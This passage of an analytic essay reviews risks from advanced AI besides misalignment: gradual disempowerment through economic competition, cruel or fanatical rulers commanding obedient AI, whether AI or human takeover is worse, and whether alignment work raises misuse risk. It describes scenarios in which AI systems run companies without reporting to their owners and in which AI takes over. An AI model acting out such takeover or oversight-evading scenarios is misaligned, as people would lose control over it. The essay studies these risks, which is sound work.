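Suppose a country has 100 companies, each with one owner, and all the owners want people to keep running the economy. An owner who replaces human managers with AI earns an extra 5 a year. This also makes the economy a little harder for people to understand and control, a loss worth 0.1 a year to each of the 100 owners. An owner who automates therefore makes a net gain of 4.9, whatever the others do. But if all 100 automate, each gains 5 and loses 10, so every owner ends up worse off by 5 a year.

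These figures are invented. The example doesn't require any AI to misbehave. Each owner's AI could explain the whole problem and still correctly advise automating, because an owner who held back alone would lose 4.9 a year. A good adviser would also suggest an agreement not to automate. Each member would give up 5 and avoid a loss of 0.1 for every company that joined, so the agreement would be worthwhile only with more than 50 members. A law could bind all 100 companies if they were in one country. If they were in many countries, somebody would have to persuade enough governments to take part.

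Duvenaud sees the same problem in online video. Viewers regret watching clickbait and its makers know it is clickbait, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every video maker a faithful AI wouldn't change that.

### Could an economy run without people?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a more extreme case. Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with each other. With new factories that can build almost anything, they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The human workers retire on generous terms, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.

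The cheap goods make the companies hard to challenge in court, because judges in competition cases look for harm to consumers. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing. Countries with loose rules boom, so stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. In the end, the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

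Critch tells the story three ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate to keep up with the companies. All three end the same way because competition to produce drives them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing one AI system or shutting down one company might therefore change very little.

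In the discussion of the story, Paul Christiano asked why shareholders would do so badly if the AI running their companies served them. He argued that a faithful AI would warn the board well before food and oxygen ran short, and would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories, so the systems in the story must be badly misaligned. Critch replied that the boards would have told their AI systems to stop checking in with them, because it was slow and rival companies had given it up. He said every board would wish the others would slow down, but they would have failed to make a deal.

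Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's on extinction. An AI isn't trying to do what its owner wants if it knows its work will kill the owner and carries on because the owner once told it to hurry. But Critch's reply explains how owners could lose track of what their companies are doing, which would be bad even without extinction if they couldn't regain control.

They also disagreed about how expensive it is to look after people. Christiano considered an owner who reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the fall is only about 31%. Either way, the owner is thousands of times richer than at the start and could easily afford food. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting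 people is tiny, but thought that companies which ignored people could pull ahead quickly at the beginning. His conclusion depends on how far ahead they could get, which he didn't specify.

### Wouldn't people still own the AI?

Duvenaud argues that owning all the AI might not secure people's wealth or power, even though its profits would go to them and could make them richer than ever without working. He points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but they ended up as figureheads.

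The aristocrats owned land when the new wealth came from factories. The comparison fits ordinary people, who mostly own their labour and perhaps a house, better than it fits people with large stakes in AI companies, who own the equivalent of the factories. Duvenaud pointed out in August 2025 that an average person who expected AI to be the next big thing couldn't directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. That barrier can disappear when a company goes public, but people with no savings still couldn't buy shares.

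The kings are a closer match, since they formally owned the country and still lost control of it. But they depended on parliaments for money and on nobles for soldiers, and those people had their own aims and could bargain with them. A faithful AI wouldn't bargain with its owner. Kings also gave up some power because books by commoners sometimes convinced them to, and AI-made culture could affect owners in a similar way. The British royal family is still very rich, though, so its history is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they will lose their income.

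Owning shares in a company also doesn't mean that the company serves your interests. It could raise its share price by polluting the town you live in, which would make you richer but harm your health. An AI that faithfully maximised the share price would make this problem worse, while one that served all of the shareholders' interests, including their health, would try to avoid it.

Davidson makes a related objection about culture, that AI systems will make the films and books people want as long as people have money to spend. Duvenaud agrees that this market could survive, but thinks it would be tiny compared with everything machines produced for each other, and would last only as long as nobody with more power wanted it gone.

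*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines when people's property would be safe from AI that doesn't care about them. It finds that their share is secure only while the value of their help to the AI, plus what the AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share they need. Suppose people need 1% of all resources. If their help is worth 2% to the AI, it has reason to leave them alone. That reason disappears if their help becomes worthless and the AI would lose only 0.2% by taking the 1%. Legal rights don't change this, because the AI benefits from respecting them only while continued trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules.

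The result doesn't apply directly to a faithful AI, because such an AI acts on at least one person's wishes. But the same calculation applies to a government or rich owner who commands faithful AI and no longer needs anyone else. Whether other people keep their property then depends on what whoever commands the AI wants.

Duvenaud expects the competition for resources to come late, perhaps after people have lived comfortably in luxury apartments for a long time. Once the machine economy had doubled enough times, land or energy would become scarce again. A family living on an acre would start to look selfish when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. He notes that people already defend property taxes because the taxes push older couples out of houses bigger than they need.

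His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system, so AI systems could leave much of it to people while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would make that deal. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest. Without such a government, whoever lives next to the last trees has a good reason to cut them down. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people eventually lose even a small income. His replies make a decent case that ownership wouldn't give most people much influence, but a much weaker case that they would starve.

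### Wouldn't faithful advisers warn us?

Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. If everyone had an AI that understood politics and served their interests, they could see trouble coming and vote accordingly. He first objects that seeing a problem doesn't solve it. People can see a world war approaching, and their attempts to prevent it can make it more likely. Companies still tend to become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone knows about this tendency.

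AI advisers could also help people make the agreements they need, if the help comes early enough. Duvenaud expects people's influence to fall while the ability to coordinate improves. If people reach good agreements while they still have influence, they can make sure the terms include them; otherwise, machines or their owners will coordinate without everyone else.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion of Critch's story, was more optimistic. He thought AI that tries to help its user and doesn't lie would remove most of the risk in Critch's scenario. He pointed out that a few governments control a large part of the world economy and can force companies to obey. Honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders that an unregulated race would kill them along with everyone else. He expected the leaders to act on this warning, much as they have avoided nuclear war.

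That argument is convincing when the leaders would die too. It is less convincing when people lose power slowly while their leaders stay comfortable and in office, because the advisers serve the leaders and might correctly tell them they have nothing to fear.

Duvenaud's other reply is that a government could have better AI advisers than its citizens. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help its user build a bomb. A government could extend that restriction to organising a very effective protest, and keep an unrestricted system for itself. Citizens would then have what Duvenaud calls "hobbled civilian versions". This is a serious worry because governments need some restrictions anyway, and the same technical controls work for both purposes. But courts and voters could still object if they noticed in time. The government would also be taking power from its citizens on purpose, so this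 doesn't show that people would lose power when nobody intends it.

### Could voters act early?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the objection further, arguing that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, so they can tax its profits and support those who lose their jobs. It adds that such taxes might even do less economic damage than taxes on workers, since an AI may not choose leisure over work when taxed.

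Duvenaud expects voters to try to keep their power and fail. He thinks every politician will promise to protect jobs or keep people in charge, but none will have a workable way to slow automation while other countries press ahead. He adds that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Wiblin isn't sure international rivalry would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's freedoms, especially while people still have money and can protest. Duvenaud concedes that leaders might see the danger and coordinate early enough.

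Voters may also be distracted by other problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which officials rush from one visible crisis to the next and don't address the slower loss of people's place in the economy. After thirty years in this scenario, there are still elections, but representatives only approve recommendations from systems that nobody understands.

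Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what societies do. He examines two of them, including Kulveit's, and objects that their feedback loops only make things worse. In these scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history is full of conflict over new technology. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause political upheaval, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

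Opposition on that scale would make a quiet, steady decline much less likely. But it might not leave people with more power. A frightened public might demand good laws, or it might support a leader who promises order and takes emergency powers. Jedlička says the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, so his criticism is a better reason to doubt any single forecast than to expect a good outcome.

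Another critic, in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the assumption by Kulveit and his co-authors that institutions now serve people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. If that assumption is wrong, voters start from a weaker position than Kulveit's paper supposes, and some of what people blame on AI had already happened without it.

### What evidence is there so far?

Countries that live on oil are the closest thing to a test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares future states that live on AI revenue with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well off, contrary to the paper's claim that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is the more useful example because its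 citizens share in the wealth but have very little say in politics.

Norway also has a great deal of oil, and it is a rich democracy. Duvenaud attributes this to a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the money. This suggests that how a government treats people depends heavily on the institutions in place beforehand, and not on oil income alone. But even oil states need human soldiers, officials and engineers, and Norway still collects taxes from people with jobs. A fully automated state would be a harsher test of institutions than either country has faced.

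The token tax paper proposes that governments start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make the state more dependent on AI and less dependent on its workers, which is the problem the paper describes. The tax would protect people better if they had a right to the money that a later government couldn't easily cancel.

In the United States, labour's share of income has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak, according to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026). This is a relative fall, so a share of 65% would have dropped to about 53%. The paper attributes the decline first to globalisation and automation, and later to the rise of "superstar" companies. Most of the decline came before modern AI, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do. Political power also didn't simply fall with the labour share, since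 millions of Black Americans in the South gained an effective right to vote in the 1960s.

Workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If an economy triples in size while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total pay still rises by half. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models when this can happen. More AI lowers labour's share if companies can substitute AI for workers easily enough, but wages keep rising unless substitution is easier still. In the model's main example, 10% more AI capital reduces labour's share by about 1%. People could thus become less important to the economy for years with few complaining, because their pay would be going up.

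Measuring disempowerment directly is harder. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that most proposed measures can't distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may have lost control of the project, or may be building things that used to require a whole team. The author suggests also interviewing the people who use the AI.

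*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of AI models. It distinguishes this from permanent, society-wide disempowerment, but describes how the first could lead to the second. If people working with AI produce things that don't reflect human values, and they outcompete people working without AI, a growing share of important work will not reflect those values.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many people belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision. A committee of nine people who always accept an AI's advice would still count as entirely human on this measure. They also suggest that organisations check whether they could go back to human decision-making, which means keeping the skills and knowledge it would require. This check avoids the problem, and a hospital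 could do it by running a ward without AI for a week.

### Is it a catastrophe if people are rich and safe?

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of power as one only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement.

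Duvenaud thinks a good future would probably hand most decisions to AI, provided that people would approve of the results if asked. He fears that competition will instead shape the future, whether or not people would approve. Whatever beings win will probably have sight and memory, because those are useful, but family farms, particular languages and children's laughter may not survive unless somebody protects them.

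Wiblin raised the counterargument that if AI systems can have wellbeing and most people refuse to care about it, human control could itself be a moral disaster, and people losing power might be an improvement. Duvenaud replied that it would be lucky if competition produced kinder rulers, since the winners might well mistreat other AI systems in turn. That is a fair objection to simply letting competition run, but it doesn't show that human control is better, because people have mistreated many other beings too.

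People who are comfortable but powerless are in danger partly because their comfort depends on somebody else's continued goodwill. A drought, a new ruler or a better use for their land could end it, and they would have no way to object. Even if their comfort lasted, they couldn't correct a serious mistake about what the rest of the future should contain. That outcome may reasonably seem disappointing to someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people on Earth, but catastrophic to someone who cares about everything civilisation could become.

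An estimate of the remaining risk can depend heavily on whether it counts cases where people permanently lose their influence but stay rich and safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that people have a 20% chance of permanently losing their influence after developers solve alignment, and that they stay rich and safe in half of those cases. A forecaster who counts every case would add 20 percentage points to the remaining risk, while one who counts only the cases where people suffer or die would add 10.

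## What if the person in control is cruel or fanatical?

People who have lost all their influence may still live well if whoever commands the AI is kind, or doesn't care what they do. But if that person is a sadist, or thinks most of humanity deserves punishment, people could suffer for as long as the regime lasts. AI that works exactly as intended could therefore lead to an s-risk.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) calls the scale of an s-risk astronomical. Suffering usually reaches that scale in these scenarios because civilisation has spread into space or created digital minds, meaning computer programs that can feel. Philosophers disagree about whether a program could. In the worst outcomes, miserable lives outnumber happy ones. But if the population is big enough, a small tortured minority would also count as an s-risk,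 even in an otherwise flourishing civilisation. A forecaster who counts only existential catastrophes might leave that case out of n.

Most misaligned AIs would have little reason to cause such suffering. Most goals an AI could have don't depend on whether anyone suffers, as DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies these dangers. An AI that wanted to cover the Earth in solar panels might kill everyone, but would gain nothing by keeping them in pain. But people sometimes want others to suffer, out of revenge, because they believe in punishment or because they enjoy dominating others, and an intent-aligned AI would help them.

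One exception is a near miss, where developers try to teach an AI to reduce suffering but make a mistake. The AI might then increase suffering instead, because it has learned to treat suffering as important. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this, when a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly. A complete solution to alignment would prevent near misses, but it would not protect against a cruel person who controls the AI.

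### Malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel people in power could do permanent damage to humanity's future. By "malevolent" they mean someone with very high levels of at least some of these traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no concern for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
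- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 filmed as they were executed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

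Cruel or fanatical people may be more likely than others to gain power, partly because they want it more and are willing to lie for it. Where politics is violent and lawless, anyone who won't betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. People also often fail to recognise who is cruel or fanatical. Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but didn't think he was wrong about Stalin himself. Psychological tests might not help much, because a clever person can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so psychologists know least about those who don't get caught.

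Althaus and Baumann see a correlation between malevolent rulers and atrocities, but admit that this doesn't prove the rulers' personalities were the cause. Researchers can't test the personalities of dead dictators, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability could both bring malevolent people to power and cause atrocities directly, and having power may make people crueller. However, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. That is some evidence that personality matters, although the Soviet Union had also changed by the time they ruled. Althaus and Baumann also think malevolent leaders worsen broader dangers, such as extremism and great-power war, but they call the evidence for this fairly weak.

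A ruler's personality would probably matter more if he had obedient AI. Stalin needed many officials and guards to carry out his orders, and eventually he died. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI and the ability to live forever by uploading his mind to a computer, in which case nobody would be left to restrain him.

### Fanatical rulers

A ruler can also cause terrible suffering without being selfish or sadistic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win, including brutal violence. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest cases of deliberate mass killing since 1800. It attributes the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to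 geopolitical competition and greed.

That count depends on what qualifies as fanaticism. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader cited the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged while presenting themselves as defenders of liberal democracy. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be true, but if an ideology counts as fanatical because it led to mass killing, fanatics will be responsible for most mass killings by definition.

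The count also leaves out two things forecasters need to know: how likely a fanatic is to control advanced AI, and how often fanatics in power commit atrocities as severe as those counted. It shows only how many of the worst atrocities involved fanatics.

Fanatics could be especially dangerous with obedient AI because they may believe that cruelty is right. A comment under the essay on the forum LessWrong contrasts them with "pure conquerors", who would have no obvious motive to make anyone suffer forever and might be open to compromise or persuasion.

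The essay reports its own survey, in six countries, of how common extreme views about punishment are. One question was whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The analysis covered answers from 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Those percentages include only people who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

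These results are alarming, but they probably exaggerate how many people would really do it. People can agree with an abstract statement without having to act on it, some click through online surveys without thinking, and the samples didn't represent whole countries. The researchers also excluded about two-thirds of the 3,082 people they surveyed. Still, if only 1% of people meant it, and dictators were no worse than everyone else, one dictator in a hundred would want to build a hell, and a dictator with obedient AI wouldn't need anyone else to agree.

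Having the AI follow what the ruler would want after long reflection might not help. The essay imagines a theocratic leader who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and gains control of a superintelligence in 2040. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that took his deepest wishes seriously might decide to spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead. When Soares said idealised values would guarantee a utopia, he meant humanity's values, not those of one fanatic.

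The essay argues that fanatics will probably lose in the end. The three authoritarian states it describes as clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce about 0.5% of the world's output, and the leading AI companies are American. Fanatics also make serious mistakes. For example, the Nazis drove out many Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped to defeat them. But a fanatical group could steal an advanced model or seize a country that already has one. It could also survive as one power among several. According to the essay, fanatics who controlled only 1% of a civilisation spread across the universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

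### Would a misaligned AI be worse?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one (*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, January 2025).

Davidson bases his argument on how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. Developers reward AI for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor it much more closely. He therefore expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does.

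A reader cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But the model had no money at stake, so it gave up nothing by being generous.

Typical people and typical AI systems don't take over the world, though, so Davidson compares the ones that would. If an AI takes over, its developers clearly failed to make it obedient. He considers this only moderate evidence that its other values are bad, because an AI could care about people's welfare and still be willing to seize power. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually self-obsessed. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent and are 30 times as likely as others to seize power. They would then make up about 23% of the people who did so. (Both inputs are invented.)

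Davidson also gives reasons why a human takeover might be better than an AI takeover. A dictator with total security and unlimited wealth has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AI systems may also do most of their training on tasks like programming, where they earn rewards for getting work done. Such an AI might care about things like never falling behind schedule, and use the future for something people would find worthless. In the version that Forethought later published, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he softened his claim that people who seize power probably have dark traits, saying only that they are more likely to have them, but his overall view stayed the same.

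Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right only if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, AI is more likely to take over, and its values are likely to be worse if it does. Another reader gave the example of a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. A superintelligence could similarly end up with a goal nobody intended, and many such goals would lead to human extinction, which hardly any competent person wants.

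The same reader argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people. A human ruler might therefore keep people around for love or admiration. Most people also value happiness and friendship, so an ordinary selfish ruler would probably want at least some others to flourish. But a ruler who wants everyone to cower in fear also needs other people. An opponent in the discussion thought that AI companions could replace people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed anyone's cooperation.

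Some readers thought a human ruler's weaknesses would protect everyone else, since humans sleep, can be killed and eventually die, and their children may be kinder. But a ruler with advanced AI might escape most of these limits. The stronger reply to Davidson is that a bad regime can improve as long as people are alive, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to prefer most human dictators to an AI that kills everyone, but not to prefer a dictator who would keep people in agony and could never lose power.

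One reader, who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought human takeover was probably better on average. That view is compatible with most of Davidson's worries about sadism and revenge, because human rulers could be better on average and still cause most of the very worst outcomes.

The comparison also matters less for remaining risk than it may seem to. Preventing an AI takeover doesn't automatically put a dictator in charge, so Davidson's question applies only where a person takes over instead. And if a little more alignment research is enough to prevent the AI takeover, alignment would only narrowly have failed without it. One reader noted that a nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values.

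### Suffering that nobody wants

Two rulers whose AIs obey them could cause enormous suffering even if neither is cruel. Suppose one threatens to torture millions of digital minds unless the other, who cares about those minds, gives up some territory. To make the threat believable, the first ruler orders an AI to carry it out automatically if the other refuses. The second, hoping to discourage threats, has already ordered an AI never to give in. If neither learns of the other's order in time, the torture goes ahead, although both would have preferred almost any deal.

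DiGiovanni warns about conflicts of this kind between AI systems and attributes them to the same causes as wars between rational states. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent rulers to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, which would make such conflicts more likely. Good AI advisers could help by finding a compromise or designing commitments that leave room for one. DiGiovanni therefore considers research on cooperation between AI systems a more reliable way to reduce s-risks than alignment research.

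Indifference can also cause suffering on a huge scale. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020. Most people who buy meat don't want animals to suffer, but they want cheap meat. An intent-aligned AI running the farms would continue the same practices unless its owners asked it to stop.

Digital minds could be in a similar position. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that. A company that needed billions of digital workers might therefore find that the cheapest ones could suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that even a superintelligence that cared about all humans might ignore the suffering of its own subprograms. They also worry about games, where players already kill thousands of computer-controlled characters, which would be horrifying if the characters could feel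 it. Nobody knows how complex a program would have to be before it could suffer, so these dangers could be enormous or non-existent.

Sotala and Gloor discuss two arguments for optimism. West argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so they will stop using cruel methods once kinder ones are cheaper. Meat grown from cells, for example, could replace animal farming. Shulman's argument assumes that intense pleasure takes no more resources to produce than intense pain. If so, even a weak preference for kindness would lead people to create more pleasure than pain. Both arguments are reasons to think a mostly miserable future is less likely, but neither rules out a happy civilisation with a very large number of victims.

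### How much should a rare outcome count?

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that with alignment solved there is a 10% chance of extinction and a separate 10% chance that a dictator takes permanent control of the world. If one in a hundred such dictators creates a hell, the chance of a hell is 0.1%. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and the hell −W. Compared with a good future, the expected loss is 0.1 from extinction and 0.001 × (1 + W) from the hell.

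| Badness of the hell (W) | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from the hell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10 |

Suppose a cruel or fanatical ruler creating a hell is 100 times less likely than extinction. If the hell would be as bad as a good future would be good, the risk of extinction matters 50 times as much as the risk of hell. The ratio is 50 rather than 100 because the hell would both lose the good future and add an equal amount of harm. If the hell would be 10,000 times as bad as a good future would be good, the risk of hell matters about 100 times as much as the risk of extinction.

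W depends on moral views, so no experiment can measure it. For classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, W is about 1 if the hell contains as many miserable lives as the good future would contain happy ones. Other people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them, W has no upper limit, so any chance of a hell, even one in a trillion, outweighs a 10% chance of extinction. Some people also think that helping existing people matters much more than creating new happy ones. On that view, extinction is a smaller loss, so the hell matters relatively more.

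W also depends on how many victims there are. If 1% of people live in torment and everyone else lives well, a classical utilitarian would value that future at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, almost as much as a perfect one. Someone who gives each tormented life 1,000 times the weight of a happy one would value it at 0.99 − 10, or about −9.

People who are unsure about morality might average W across different moral views. Someone who is 99% confident that W is 1, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 10,000, gets an average of about 101. A view that this person almost completely rejects is then enough to make the hell outweigh extinction. There is no agreed way to put different moral views on the same scale, so it isn't clear that such an average means anything.

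The probabilities are nearly as uncertain. If only one dictator in 10,000 would build a hell, W would have to exceed 9,999 for the hell to matter more than extinction. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. They may disagree less than it seems, since Sotala and Gloor also include milder outcomes, but neither they nor DiGiovanni give a number. Althaus and Baumann don't estimate the chance that a malevolent person will control advanced AI.

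Remaining risk is a probability, so the hell in this example adds only 0.1 percentage points to it, however large W is. Two forecasters could agree on a remaining risk of 20% and still disagree completely about how bad the future is likely to be.

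## Can success at alignment make the other dangers worse?

Solving alignment might change the risks from misuse, coups, war and the other dangers, though most of the calculations so far assume it would not. AI that reliably obeys is more useful to people with bad aims. It is also easier to sell and to trust, which could attract more investment and speed up the AI race. Solving alignment could also remove a shared fear of misaligned AI that might otherwise have led rival governments to cooperate.

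These effects would have to be fairly large to make solving alignment a mistake. With the invented figures from the first section (a 20% risk from misalignment and 10% from everything else), a solution cuts the total risk from 30% to 12.5%. To cancel that gain, the other dangers would have to become 2.4 times as likely, or 1.5 times as likely on Christiano's figures. On Critch's figures, an increase of about a tenth would be enough, because he thinks so much of the danger comes from sources other than misalignment.

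These forecasts may already include some of the increase. In most of Christiano's scenarios without a takeover, AI presumably does roughly what people want, so his 24% for other dangers already covers much of the harm people might do with it.

### Does alignment help the wrong people?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, while an aligned one gives similar power to whoever controls it. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that has other goals, so this kind of misuse depends on fairly good alignment.

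They don't think the dilemma is inescapable. An AI is always aligned with somebody, and the people in danger are the ones it leaves out, so an AI that served everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned AI might be aligned enough not to take over but too unreliable to run a coup, or it might be obedient enough to carry out one terrible attack and still take over later. An AI that keeps up with changes in its owner's goals is less likely to turn against the owner but more useful for a long campaign against everyone else.

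In practice, though, they think several common techniques probably make misuse easier:

- In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It will learn a criminal's preferences just as well. Even without any training to refuse, a model that nobody has trained to be helpful and honest is less useful to a poisoner.
- Constitutional AI replaces most of the human raters with a model that applies written principles. The researchers who introduced it warned that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.
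- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest. The same method can make it more deceptive.
- Corrigibility means that an AI accepts correction from people. Anyone who gains control of a corrigible AI can therefore give it new goals.

Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs. It could stop users from tricking the model into helping them do harm, and it gives nobody a new way to choose the model's goals. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

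Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base this argument on how the techniques work, and they admit that it is speculative. They don't estimate how much misuse would increase. Most of the techniques require more access than an ordinary customer has, so they mainly help developers, people who control developers, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights.

Developers could choose an alignment target that includes refusing harmful orders. An AGI trained to resist misuse might be very good at it, since it would be smarter than the person misusing it. But customers pay for AI that does what they ask, and making an AI corrigible conflicts with making it refuse. Someone with the model's weights could also train it to stop refusing.

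Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on the work of Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that intent-aligned AGI would give its operators far more power than any existing technology does. On his view, misalignment is mostly a danger of the transition to AGI and nearly disappears once people know how to align it. Abuse remains a danger for as long as aligned AGI exists, because its owners can change their minds or lose control of it to someone worse. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 0.5% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the cumulative chance would reach 20% after about 45 years.

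The contrast between misalignment as a one-off danger and abuse as a recurring one is probably overstated. Misalignment may also recur, because alignment methods can fail on later systems, and better laws and institutions could reduce the yearly chance of abuse. But Friederich is right that a forecast covering only the first decade would miss much of the danger from abuse.

His alternative is a "symbiosis" with AGI that isn't aligned with any particular person. People would develop it over generations as a shared institution, somewhat like a constitutional court or a university system with academic freedom, with enough independence to resist anyone who tried to seize it. He doubts that laws limiting a president's access to obedient AGI would be enough, because the AGI wouldn't resist a president who broke them.

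This is closer to value alignment than to no alignment, and it looks at least as hard as intent alignment. The designers would have to make the AGI independent without giving it goals that harm people. If they made a mistake, they might have built an AGI designed to resist them.

Some critics of intent alignment want researchers to work first on AI that follows democratically chosen values. They worry that if intent-aligned AGI comes first, its owners will gain power that they would have to give up under democratically aligned AI. The owners would then have a reason to obstruct such AI, and their lead over everyone else could grow in the meantime. The political point is convincing, but researchers may not be able to choose the order, because a method that reliably makes an AI follow a parliament's values could probably also make it follow a general's.

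There is still a good reason to accept more misuse risk in exchange for less misalignment risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that society has much more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Police can watch suspects, companies can check who their customers are, and courts can hold developers liable. None of this would do much against a released AI already capable of defeating everyone. Even if alignment replaced misalignment risk with an equal amount of misuse risk, people would be better able to reduce it.

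### Does alignment speed up the race?

Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment research can increase the danger even if nobody with bad aims controls the first superintelligence. Alignment makes AI a better product, which brings in money and talent, so superintelligence arrives sooner. Superintelligence then speeds up all of science, including the discovery of dangerous technologies, while governments adapt no faster than before.

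Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive technologies. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but Nielsen gives fire as a small-scale example of cheap destruction, since anyone can start one for free. In 2014 the United States lost about $55 billion to fires despite spending some $273 billion on protection.

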